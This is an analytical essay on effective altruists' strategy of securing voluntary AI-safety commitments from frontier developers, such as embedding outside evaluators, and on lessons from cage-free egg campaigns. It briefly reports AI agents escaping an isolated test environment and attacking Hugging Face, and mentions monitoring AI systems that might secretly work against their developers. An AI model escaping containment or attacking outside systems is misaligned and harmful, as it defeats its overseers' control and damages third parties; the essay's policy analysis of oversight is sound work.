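# Corporate commitments on AI safety as an effective altruist strategy, and how to judge their effect

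## What effective altruists ask of AI companies, and why companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Several organisations with ties to it try to lower the risks of advanced AI by asking the companies that build it for specific changes in how they work. Each request is called an ask. Advocates hope the company will respond with a commitment, a public statement of what it will do, and then keep it. Unless a law makes it binding, a commitment is voluntary and the company can drop it.

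Outside evaluators are groups independent of a company that test what its models can do and whether its safeguards hold. Until recently, they often got access only to the finished model, shortly before release. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked all frontier developers (the companies building models at or near the highest current level of capability) to let evaluators work inside each company with the same access as its highly privileged employees. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, also asked that evaluators keep editorial control, be protected from retaliation, and be free to publish with only narrow, time-limited redactions.

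The evaluators are meant to see evidence that outsiders cannot, find dangers that the company has missed or played down, and tell its board and the public. The company would then change how it trains or uses the model, making a catastrophe a little less likely.

People outside the effective altruism movement also make this request. They include two of the signatories, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. All the signatories signed in a personal capacity.

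### The movement, its test and its organisations

The news agency AFP traces effective altruism's ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risks, including AI, which has made the movement controversial in Washington.

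Effective altruists usually choose between problems by asking how important each one is, how tractable, and how neglected. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in this area, uses a version of the test: the Wikipedia article *Coefficient Giving* describes a search for problems that are large, tractable and neglected relative to their size. The three questions have a standard formal version, in which they multiply:

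$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{\% rise in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% rise in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

The factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The intermediate terms cancel, so the product is the good that one more dollar does. An enormous problem therefore scores zero if nobody can make progress on it. For AI risk, most effective altruists take the importance as given, and the argument for going to companies is mainly about tractability. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives at least a hint about neglectedness. It reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said the nonprofit struggles to hire enough researchers.

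Six organisations recur in this field. Some of them do not call themselves effective altruist, so the tie needs spelling out in each case.

- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants. Nearly all its money has come from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, according to the watchdog site InfluenceWatch. Karnofsky co-founded it, and it still funds groups that build the EA community.
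- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests frontier models and reviews companies' risk assessments. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, to which Open Philanthropy gave a grant. That is a fairly thin tie, and METR describes itself by its research, without reference to the movement.
- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, studies policy. It began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an early home of EA thinking about catastrophe, and Open Philanthropy has funded it. Its director of policy signed the evaluators' letter.
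- 80,000 Hours gives career advice and runs a podcast. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, co-founded it.
- AI Lab Watch began as one person's unfunded scorecard of what AI companies do for safety. Its author launched it on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.
- The Midas Project campaigns in public against companies that it considers careless. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from The Humane League, an animal charity, as Johnston notes in his profile on a funding site. He announced the project on the EA Forum and Johnston later ranked it first on his own ballot in a vote among charities there.

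### Why start with companies

Karnofsky makes the case for companies at length in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and is married to its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, which gives him a big financial stake in the company, as he says in the interview. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is Daniela's brother and was once Karnofsky's roommate, though AFP reports that he denies being part of the effective altruism movement.

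Effective altruists focus on companies partly because very few firms build frontier models. METR lists five with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. An advocate who persuades all five can influence much of frontier development, though the list leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer.

Companies can also change faster than laws. In a legislature, Karnofsky says, a million stakeholders fight over every line. In the campaigns for cage-free eggs that Open Philanthropy funded, by contrast, a small protest could be enough to get a pledge out of a food company, and he calls the tractability of changing companies "massively higher". More recently, Dario Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic. By 15 October, 33 days later, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal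 systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had a head start, having already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, but it is hard to imagine a statute moving that fast.

Effective altruists also hope that company practice will become law. Once a company has tried out a safeguard, regulators can mandate something already tested. The signatories of the evaluators' letter say they want their conditions codified and enforced.

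Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, objected that advocates could pursue mandatory rules instead, which bind every company at once, so that none loses ground by obeying. Karnofsky agreed and went further, saying he sees no way to a low level of risk from AI unless government policy plays an important role. But he argues that company work makes the situation better, even if it doesn't make it good, and that advocates should not pass up easy improvements while they wait for legislation.

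Karnofsky says that the egg campaigns worked only because there were measures that helped the animals and cost companies little. He also thinks that many of the players in the AI race want to race and would be delighted if Anthropic stopped, so he rejects the common picture in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody dares to go first. If he is right, a voluntary commitment that makes a company fall behind in the race will not spread to its rivals, and the strategy can deliver only safeguards that leave competitive positions about where they were. The central disagreement between supporters of the strategy and its critics is probably whether such safeguards achieve much.

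Even embedded evaluators, who need little more from a company than desks and staff time, run into this limit because they put its secrets at risk. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear that trade secrets would leak.

### Inside work, negotiation and public pressure

People who want to change a company can take a job there. Karnofsky says he likes his job at Anthropic partly because he can test his own safety ideas there, even harebrained ones. An employee can try an idea, find and fix the many ways it breaks or costs more than expected, and end up with a version cheap enough for competitors to copy. But taking the job makes an employee less independent, and Karnofsky admits that nobody would regard him as neutral now, wherever he worked.

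Others negotiate from outside. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to partner with AI companies on periodic assessments of each company as a whole, and to combine these into a public account of the industry. Such a negotiator can offer a company expertise and, if its findings are favourable, some credibility, and it needs the company's consent in return. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts access to models and free use of them from the companies it assesses. A company that dislikes a report can decline to take part in the next one.

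A pressure campaign is organised public action that makes it damaging for a company to refuse a request, and it doesn't need the company's consent. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) describes the group's method as public advocacy for stronger self-governance. Its first major campaign targeted Cognition, a start-up making autonomous coding agents that had told the public almost nothing about its risk evaluations. The Midas Project refuses money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. The work can be uncomfortable. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, an AI-safety nonprofit, Johnston discusses the subpoena he received from OpenAI and the tactics he borrowed from animal-rights campaigns.

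Karnofsky expects pressure to work somewhat differently on AI companies than it did on food companies. AI companies are bigger and, he thinks, more willing to ignore a protest. But they compete for staff partly by claiming to care about safety, so press coverage that embarrasses employees may influence them more than a picket would. Wiblin was doubtful, pointing out that xAI was still hiring after its Grok model drew wide coverage for identifying itself as Hitler. Karnofsky replied that some companies will always lag, but that the world is still safer than if nobody had tried.

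### Five steps from ask to lower risk

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an action is supposed to produce a result. For corporate commitments, there are five steps: the ask, the commitment, follow-through, additional conduct, and lower risk. If any step fails completely, the commitment has no effect. The evaluators' case is recent and unfinished, but it already shows how each step can go wrong.

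A company could fully grant an ask, such as access to a model just before release, without reducing the danger. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which is an evaluator and would benefit from broader access, adds that a dangerous model may do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, and that much depends on the company's monitoring, which nobody can inspect by testing the model alone.

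A company may refuse a request, or agree to something vaguer than advocates wanted. AI Lab Watch argues that companies should announce good actions as well as take them, since an announcement draws attention to the action and makes it more likely to happen. That works only if the announcement is specific enough to check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge is much easier to satisfy than the promise of employee-level access, and a company with two commitments on the same subject can keep only the weaker one and cite it as a commitment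 kept.

In the newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects OpenAI of doing this. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors and presented the agreements as meeting the accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. OpenAI seems to have done only part of what it committed to do. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are credible and their work is worth having, but that it falls short of employee-level access. That seems right based on the published terms, though OpenAI calls this a first phase.

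Anthropic has gone further with METR. It cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. So far only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

It is easiest to give a pledge too much credit on additionality, the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November and based on some eleven weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff, did not result from the September pledge. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began well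 before the pledge and was separate from it. Access to unreleased models was not new either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company had already supplied its most capable internal model, along with the model's raw reasoning. The pledge may have added a standing presence in the building and firmer rights to publish, which are worth something but much less than giving outsiders access for the first time.

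Whether any of this lowers risk depends on what a company does with the findings. The November assessment shows some of what access can reveal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much AI development was accelerating at the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing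 that the details could help rivals speed up.

A finding of that kind ought to change something, such as a training run, a security measure or a release date. McCandlish promised new safety and security steps and an account of how Anthropic measures up to its responsible scaling policy, which ties safeguards to model capabilities. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development.

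## The cage-free egg campaigns that served as the model

Effective altruists' confidence in company commitments comes largely from their experience with cage-free egg campaigns. Egg producers have long kept most of their hens in battery cages, crowded wire enclosures in which a hen cannot flap her wings. Holden Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that when Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many advocates were handing out leaflets against eating meat, protesting with fake blood or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who thought advocates would get further by targeting corporations, as some already were. Karnofsky considers this Open Philanthropy's most successful programme.

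Legislation looked unpromising in 2012. The Humane Society of the United States had so little hope of a cage-free industry that it backed a compromise bill for larger, "enriched" cages, according to Bollard and Buckland's *Crunch time for cage-free* (2025). The pork industry didn't want any law on farm animals and blocked the bill. Between 2015 and 2018, by Bollard's account, advocates won cage-free pledges from almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and caterers.

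### From a standard to a broken deadline

Advocates began with a defined standard: a company would buy eggs only from hens kept outside cages. Open Philanthropy looked into whether this helps the hens. Most cage-free farms seemed to be using aviaries, and Bollard's first, brief investigation concluded that hens were much better off in them than in battery cages. Later work qualified this slightly, since hens in aviaries seem to die at an unusually high rate while farmers are learning to run them.

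Campaigners then made a private request. Compassion in World Farming, a British charity, works closely with the industry and tries to persuade companies in meetings. Sometimes a request was enough. Jamie Harris, who has studied the histories of several social movements, says from memory that The Humane League's British branch won something like 50 commitments in its first year with one staff member, mostly by asking for what nobody had asked for before.

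If a company refused, groups such as The Humane League turned to petitions, protests and bad publicity until refusing looked more expensive than switching to cage-free eggs. Karnofsky says that once enough companies had pledged, others followed very quickly.

The company then published a commitment with a date. Kroger, a major American supermarket chain, promised to sell only cage-free eggs by 2025. Most companies chose that deadline, saying they needed the time to change their supply chains. Outsiders can check a pledge that has a date, but if the date is distant, the company can receive praise years before it has to do most of the work.

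Advocates spent those years monitoring companies' progress. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* describes how groups around the world publish report cards on what companies have promised and done. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* sorts companies with global pledges into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs". In August 2026, The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* praised Hershey and Danone for finishing years earlier and said Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed the deadline.

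Kroger gave up on its target before the deadline, saying that its customers were switching to cage-free eggs only slowly. Bollard and Buckland find this galling, because Kroger had promised to stop selling caged eggs whatever its customers chose, and has already stopped in the seven states that require it. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* publicised the missed deadline. Roughly a decade into the campaigns, the charity Animal Equality started pressing the company again, and Cervini (2026), in *Kroger sells eggs from extreme confinement*, asks the public to demand that Kroger stop selling caged eggs.

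### How many companies kept their promises

Supporters of the method give very different success rates. In 2023 Harris cited Bollard's figure that 88% of companies due to be cage-free "by the end of last year" had done so. Two years later Karnofsky put adherence at "like 50%, maybe more".

They were counting different things. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal charities, reports each year on the pledges whose deadlines have passed. According to Ethical Marketing News, its 88% figure covered 982 pledges due by the end of 2021, so Bollard was almost certainly writing in 2022 and "last year" was 2021. Karnofsky's remark links to Bollard and Buckland's article, which compares the number of companies that have fulfilled their pledges with the number that have ever pledged, including many whose deadlines had not yet passed. Open Wing Alliance (2023) and Open Wing Alliance's *New Data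 Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* give both counts for the years in between, and Ethical Marketing News' *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* gives the 2025 result.

| Deadlines covered | Kept, among pledges already due | Kept, among all pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 or earlier | 88% of 982 | no matching count (over 2,300 pledges) |
| 2022 or earlier | 89% | 1,157 of almost 2,500 (about 46%) |
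| 2023 or earlier | 89% | 1,199 of nearly 2,600 (about 46%) |
| 2024 or earlier | 92% of 1,147 | over 1,400 of over 2,700 (about 52%) |

The last entry in the right-hand column comes from Bollard and Buckland (June 2025). Both rates are correct, but the higher one gives too favorable a picture because it leaves out every pledge due in 2025, the year most companies had chosen. By then, several very large buyers were backing out. Ahold Delhaize, a supermarket group, had postponed its deadline by seven years.

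Results since then have been mixed. According to the Fair and Fowl report, most companies with global pledges had reached their 2025 goals. MGR Online's *EGGTRACK 2025* describes a separate count by Compassion in World Farming, published in 2026, that follows 852 commitments by 602 companies. On average, they were 85% of the way to cage-free, up from 75% in 2023, but this average can hide many broken promises. Among the 69 commitments the count follows in Asia and the Pacific, eleven companies missed a 2025 deadline, nine postponed theirs without publishing a plan and four withdrew.

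These rates also give a single restaurant as much weight as Walmart. Mercy For Animals' *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026) puts Walmart at 27% cage-free in the United States and 9% in Canada. It puts Costco at 85% in the United States, although Bollard and Buckland had already counted Costco as having implemented its pledge. The rates therefore also depend on who decides when a pledge has been implemented.

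Counting hens avoids some of these problems. According to Bollard and Buckland, the cage-free share of hens rose in the decade to 2025 from about 13% to 45% in the United States, from about 44% to 62% in Europe and from about 50% to 82% in Britain. That is 150 million fewer hens in cages at any one time, an enormous change by the standards of animal advocacy. Mercy For Animals puts the American share at 47% in 2026 and Canada's at 21%. But the flock figures include hens that are cage-free because the law requires it. Bollard and Buckland concede that laws in seven states may be the main reason laggards such as Walmart and Kroger have made any progress.

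### What a dollar of campaigning bought

Effective altruists often cite *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (Šimčikas, 2019) on the value of these campaigns. Saulius Šimčikas wrote it for the research group Rethink Priorities, and it covers commitments won worldwide from 2005 to 2018 for laying hens and broilers, the chickens raised for meat. A year is "affected" if a bird spends it under the promised conditions when it would otherwise have lived under worse ones, though the bird may still have a bad life.

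For hens, the calculation is roughly

$$\frac{\text{hen-years affected}}{\text{dollar}} = \frac{\text{hens otherwise caged} \times \text{share of promised change delivered} \times \text{years it lasts}}{\text{dollars spent}}$$

Šimčikas gives each input as a range that he is 90% confident contains the true value.

| Input | Range | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|
| Hens covered by pledges that would otherwise be caged | 240–390 million | 1.6 |
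| Share of promised change delivered | 48–84% | 1.75 |
| Years it lasts | 4–36 | 9 |
| Spending on cage-free campaigns | $36–84 million | 2.3 |

He allows twice for change that would have happened without the campaigns. His count of hens already excludes those that would have been cage-free anyway. He subtracts 18–26% from the American total because people in four states with laws against cages ate nearly 18% of American eggs, and some other hens were cage-free before the campaigns began. For other countries he subtracts 20–50%, partly because four of the six biggest global pledges came from retailers in Germany, which was already over 90% cage-free. Together, these deductions remove 79–180 million hens.

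The second allowance is in the number of years for which a pledge counts. It stops counting once a law would have forced the change, consumers would have demanded it, or the company has gone bankrupt or stopped keeping its pledge. Šimčikas uses an average of 15 years but admits that his reasoning does little to narrow the number down. Bollard had earlier assumed that the campaigns brought change forward by five years, which would cut the average result to a third. He considered this very conservative because as late as March 2015 a coalition backed by McDonald's and General Mills was still largely endorsing enriched cages.

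If the four inputs are independent and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, multiplying them gives about 40 hen-years per dollar, with a range of roughly 12 to 145. Around four-fifths of that spread, measured as the variance of the logarithms, comes from uncertainty about how many more years companies would have used cages if nobody had campaigned. Better accounts of what charities spent would barely narrow the range.

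The estimate leaves out some costs. Šimčikas's delivery rate is based on the assumption that advocates do nothing expensive to enforce the pledges, which he himself thinks unlikely. Compassion in World Farming estimates that following up on a commitment takes as much effort as winning it, and doubling the cost would halve the estimated effect per dollar. He also excludes volunteers' time and about $25.7 million spent on ballot initiatives in California and Massachusetts. Those initiatives also covered pigs and calves, and they probably made companies more willing to pledge.

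Part of his forecast can now be checked. He calculated that keeping every pledge would require 62–80% of American hens to be cage-free by 2026. The actual share is 47%. If 22% would have been cage-free without campaigns, which is his middle estimate, then about half of the promised additional increase has happened, partly because of state laws he didn't count, such as Michigan's. That is in the lower part of his 33–85% range for American follow-through. Egg producers came fairly close in a survey he cites, with an average guess of 43% for 2025.

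Later revisions have been both upward and downward. Šimčikas has since spent three months on a more detailed estimate, which found that reforms won through companies and legislatures affected 65 years of chicken life per dollar in 2019–2020, and about 2.5 times as many in 2016–2018. He can't publish it, so others can't check it. Open Philanthropy, meanwhile, came to think that its next dollar for farm animals would do about a fifth as much good as the average dollar in the 2019 analysis. These estimates are compatible because advocates went to the most suitable companies first, so a high average for past campaigns is a poor guide to what the next one will achieve.

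### Harris's case for copying the method

Harris argued in 2023 that people worried about AI should copy these campaigns. Animal charities had both polite negotiators and confrontational campaigners. In AI, he saw research groups such as GovAI at one end and new protest groups such as PauseAI, which wanted a moratorium on training, at the other. He found no nonprofit with permanent staff that put steady pressure on particular companies and was willing to be confrontational if meetings failed. The Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded soon afterwards, closely fits that description. Harris also proposed that AI-safety organisations, which had money but lacked expertise, pay animal charities to lend them experienced campaigners.

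Harris supported the argument with four cases from other movements. American anti-abortion activists seem to have disrupted the supply of abortions, and death penalty opponents disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs. Pressure campaigns probably made Starbucks and other chains join Fair Trade certification schemes sooner. Prison riots and strikes seem to have led to new procedures for prisoners. He acknowledged many caveats in the individual cases.

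The cases support a narrower conclusion than Harris draws. In the first two, activists made it harder for an organisation to continue an activity. An AI campaign that asks for safeguards needs the company to adopt a new practice and maintain it for years, often out of public view. Fair Trade is the closest match, but there an outside body had already written the standard and could certify who met it. Harris thinks disruption might also be useful in AI, since even a short delay could badly hurt a company in a race. But disrupting a company is a different goal from securing a commitment, and a company that protesters have delayed for months may be less willing to give outsiders access.

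### Where eggs and AI differ

A buyer and a supplier both know what "no cages" means. Even so, companies found some leeway. Mercy For Animals campaigns against what it calls "enriched-cage" loopholes, and The Humane League complains that the scope of one manufacturer's policy is unclear. Replying to Harris in 2023, Johnston worried that AI campaigners had few demands this specific, because a company cannot commit to external audits until somebody decides what the audits are, who does them and which models they cover. Advocates for broiler chickens had faced the same difficulty when they didn't yet know which breeds were best, so companies pledged to use whatever breeds a named certifier approved after further research. Johnston wanted a trusted body that could do the same for tests of AI models. The evaluators' letter of September 2026 is much more specific than the demands available to him,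 but it is about access. Asking a company to make its models safe enough is harder because, as Karnofsky says, the science of making them safer is immature.

Cage-free eggs cost American producers only 19 cents more per dozen than caged eggs in mid-2025, according to Bollard and Buckland. Target was charging $4.69 for its cheapest cage-free dozen in Chicago, against $2.99 for caged eggs, but in Michigan, where it cannot legally sell caged eggs, the cage-free dozen was $2.99. Bollard and Buckland think supermarkets are probably taking a larger margin on cage-free eggs because many customers will pay it. If so, Target and Kroger broke their pledges over a small cost that they could have passed on to customers. That should worry advocates of AI safeguards, since many of the safeguards they want would slow a company down in a race with competitors. The broiler chicken pledges are also worrying,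 because healthier breeds are more expensive to raise and Šimčikas predicted that companies would deliver only 24% of the promised change, on average, if advocates did nothing more to enforce it.

Advocates can fairly easily tell when a company has broken an egg pledge, because they can check the shelves and see whether it stops reporting before a published deadline. Some purchases, such as the liquid eggs that manufacturers buy, are harder to monitor. With AI, the important conduct takes place on a company's own computers, often months before the public sees a model. Outsiders learn about it if the company tells them or lets evaluators in, and even then the company may redact key evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. An AI campaign may therefore have to win access before it can check any other promise.

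The two cases differ most in what one company can achieve alone. A hen that leaves her cage because of Costco's commitment is better off whatever Walmart does. Some producers have built cage-free barns and kept their old cages in use, which reduces the overall gain, but a competitor's caged eggs don't put Costco's hens back in cages. An AI developer that guards its own models well removes only the danger from those models, and critics object that one careless rival could undo the gain.

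Partly kept promises are also worth less in AI than in the egg campaigns. Bollard and Buckland list seven laggards, including Walmart and Kroger, that seem to have reached at least 25% cage-free. That is enough to keep over 30 million hens out of cages, though the law may deserve most of the credit. Each additional cage-free egg does about as much good as the last, but a developer that monitors half of its AI agents could get much less than half the protection, because the agent that escapes may be one it doesn't monitor.

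## How an ask is chosen

Advocates can press a company on only a few things at once, and a pledge they win may matter very little. In *Which asks should be prioritized in animal advocacy*, the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship wrote that it expected the ask, together with a suitable way of pressing it, to be the best predictor of an animal charity's cost-effectiveness. It also estimated that the best ask under serious consideration could do up to three times as much good as the worst, according to Animal Ask, a research group it launched in 2020 to help charities choose asks. The difference is probably larger in AI, where an ask that sounds good can easily achieve nothing.

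### What advocates look for

The obvious criterion is how much risk would fall if a company did exactly what advocates asked. That depends partly on what the company would have done anyway. Karnofsky suggests asking whether a company might make the same decision just to sell more products. A developer already has commercial reasons to stop its model from insulting customers, so advocates gain little by asking for that.

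The burden a demand places on a company matters even to advocates who don't care about its profits. In 2026 Karnofsky wrote that advocates should aim for "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". A burdensome demand with a modest benefit takes up the time of the employees who care most about safety, because they often end up doing the work. It also tempts the company to follow the letter of the demand while ignoring its purpose, and it can turn people against safety measures in general.

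Taken literally, this rule favours asks that cause a company little pain but barely reduce risk. Suppose one ask removes 1 unit of risk for 1 unit of pain, and another removes 10 units of risk for 20 units of pain. The first has twice the ratio but a tenth of the benefit. If the company would accept 20 units of pain, and advocates have no other low-pain asks to add, they should choose the second. The ratio is more useful for ranking a long list of asks than for picking one.

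Karnofsky also proposes a test that avoids this problem. After watching Anthropic struggle with targets it could not realistically reach, he concluded that a company's public goals should be "ambitious, achievable, and robustly beneficial". Requiring ambition rules out the nearly useless asks. To explain achievability, he compares a company to a runner, who will finish five kilometres faster by trying to beat their own record than by trying to beat the world record. Animal advocates often neglected achievability. Faunalytics notes that many corporate deadlines were set because of campaign pressure or copied from other companies, without a realistic timetable. Animal Ask now advises campaigners to look for a "sweet spot" between ambition and practicality.

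A goal is robustly beneficial if advocates are unlikely to regret it when circumstances change or they learn more. Karnofsky is no longer sure that strong protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should take priority over defending against many smaller security threats, even though such protection seems obviously desirable.

Advocates can sometimes make an ask more robust by asking companies to be able to do something rather than to do it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, takes this approach to security in *What AI companies should do* (2024). He thought companies would eventually need enough security to withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states, but that operating this way was very costly and not yet necessary. He therefore wanted them to become able to switch to it quickly, for example within three months. He also suggested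 that the switch should cost no more than $10 billion to implement and another $10 billion a year, and slow research by no more than 75%. Such limits matter because a company that would have to stop its research altogether to make the switch doesn't really have the option.

An ask should also be specific enough that both sides know what would count as keeping it, and outsiders should be able to check whether the company has kept it. A promise never to train a model above a stated size is specific, but outsiders usually can't check it because they can't see training runs. In animal advocacy, *35 Independent Pieces of Evidence for Why New Corporate Campaigns Might* (Sarek, 2019) treats the ability to enforce pledges as a crucial consideration before starting a new campaign. If companies keep only a tiny fraction of their pledges, winning more of them may not be worth the money.

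### From hundreds of ideas to a few

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2023-2024* describes how the incubator chooses which charities to launch. Researchers start with a long list of ideas and spend more time on each one as the list gets shorter.

| Ideas left at the end of the stage | Hours spent | What researchers do |
|---|---|---|
| 150–400 | about 50 | Ask experts and organisations, read widely, remove obviously weak ideas |
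| about 50 | about 120 | Two people rate each idea independently, in 2–12 minutes |
| about 15 | about 130 | Spend 40 minutes per idea on evidence, 15 on ways it could fail and 30 on a quantitative model |
| about 10 | about 150 | Interview at least one expert per idea and spend 1.5 hours on each major doubt |
| 2–4 | 700–900 | Write in-depth reports on the top 5–10 |

More than 60% of these hours go to the last ten or so ideas. This uses research time efficiently, but an unfamiliar idea may get only a few minutes before it is rejected.

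When the incubator ranked animal asks, it rated each one on the strength of the idea, the factor most likely to limit its growth, how hard it would be to carry out, and its side effects. Humane slaughter looked promising, for example, but competent groups were already working on it. Campaigns against red meat might lead people to eat more chicken and fish, which would harm many more animals. An AI ask has a similar side effect if it slows a careful company and lets a careless one overtake it.

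Researchers can combine such ratings in a weighted factor model by weighting each criterion, scoring every option and adding up the results. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* recommends using such a model alongside other methods because it is inflexible.

It isn't clear how much this research helps. Animal Ask counted 57 major projects in a review of its first five years. Two had shown good results, and another two had helped prevent wasted resources. Seventeen had no clear impact, because the partner charity didn't use the advice, the campaign failed, or both. Fourteen concerned campaigns that were still running, and Animal Ask hadn't measured or couldn't judge the other 22. Before the group existed, the incubator had put the chance of impact at about 5% per project, so two successes is not far from what it expected. It thought the gamble worthwhile because a success could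 be so valuable.

### Lists of asks for AI companies

In spring 2023, researchers at GovAI tried to find out which practices experts already agreed on (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*). They collected 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, drawing on companies' existing practices and announced plans, published proposals, and discussions with experts and colleagues. They sent the survey to 92 people, and 51 responded. About half of the respondents worked at AI companies, and most of the rest came from academia and civil society. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

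They agreed with nearly everything, giving an average rating of 1.39. Even the least popular statement, that companies should notify each other before deploying powerful models, averaged 0.4. Risk assessments before deployment and evaluations for dangerous capabilities both averaged 1.9, third-party audits of models 1.8, and pausing development after detecting dangerous capabilities 1.6. People at AI companies were less keen on pausing than everyone else (1.4 against 1.9), although the difference was not statistically significant. Over the whole list, though, company employees agreed more than academics or people from civil society did.

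This is good evidence that the practices were respectable, but it gives advocates little help in choosing between them. Respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and Schuett and colleagues didn't ask for their reasons. The researchers suspect that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement, which they regard as "a feature, not a bug" because others could work out the details later. They also acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew.

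The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It came before the first responsible scaling policies, and by October 2024 Stein-Perlman called it "an old list". The statement that companies should treat internal deployments much like external ones averaged only 1.0, just above the bottom five. Many advocates would probably rank it near the top after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began during OpenAI's own testing.

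Stein-Perlman's own list is more selective, containing only actions he thinks a responsible frontier developer should take even if its rivals don't. Such a company would prepare to monitor its AI systems in case they were secretly working against it. It would say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is and let its staff discuss the risks in public. By the time AI could triple the pace of research, the company would also have external auditors publish their own estimates of the risk.

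For less responsible companies, *What AI companies should do* recommends asks that focus on transparency and on becoming responsible. Stein-Perlman doesn't explain this at length, but it makes sense. A company that doesn't take the danger seriously would probably carry out a complicated monitoring plan badly, but outsiders can make some use of its test results whatever its motives. He also thinks that making whistleblowing easier does less good at a company that is already fairly responsible.

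His list would be longer if companies were acting together, because each could then accept more burdensome measures without falling behind. For measures that are too burdensome to take alone, he suggests that a company commit to adopting them if it gets assurance that every other frontier developer will do the same. He also favours if-then commitments, in which a company agrees to a safeguard now but applies it only if a warning sign appears. People can accept such a plan whether or not they expect the warning sign.

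### Promising to meet a standard that nobody has written

The experts in the 2023 survey could support third-party audits without saying what an audit should include, and a company can promise one just as vaguely. Johnston had seen food companies do this. They readily said they were committed to animal welfare and would strive to give their animals happy lives, but they were much more reluctant to promise to meet a particular set of cage-free guidelines, because others could then hold them to it.

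Matthew Gray found the safety policies that AI companies wrote for the British government in 2023 hard to compare because they were vague. His comments appear in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One company offered at most $15,000 to people who reported flaws in its systems, and another at most $20,000. Gray didn't know whether the difference mattered, or whether a company that gave no figure was offering more or less. He concluded that a useful comparison would have to include the companies' track records.

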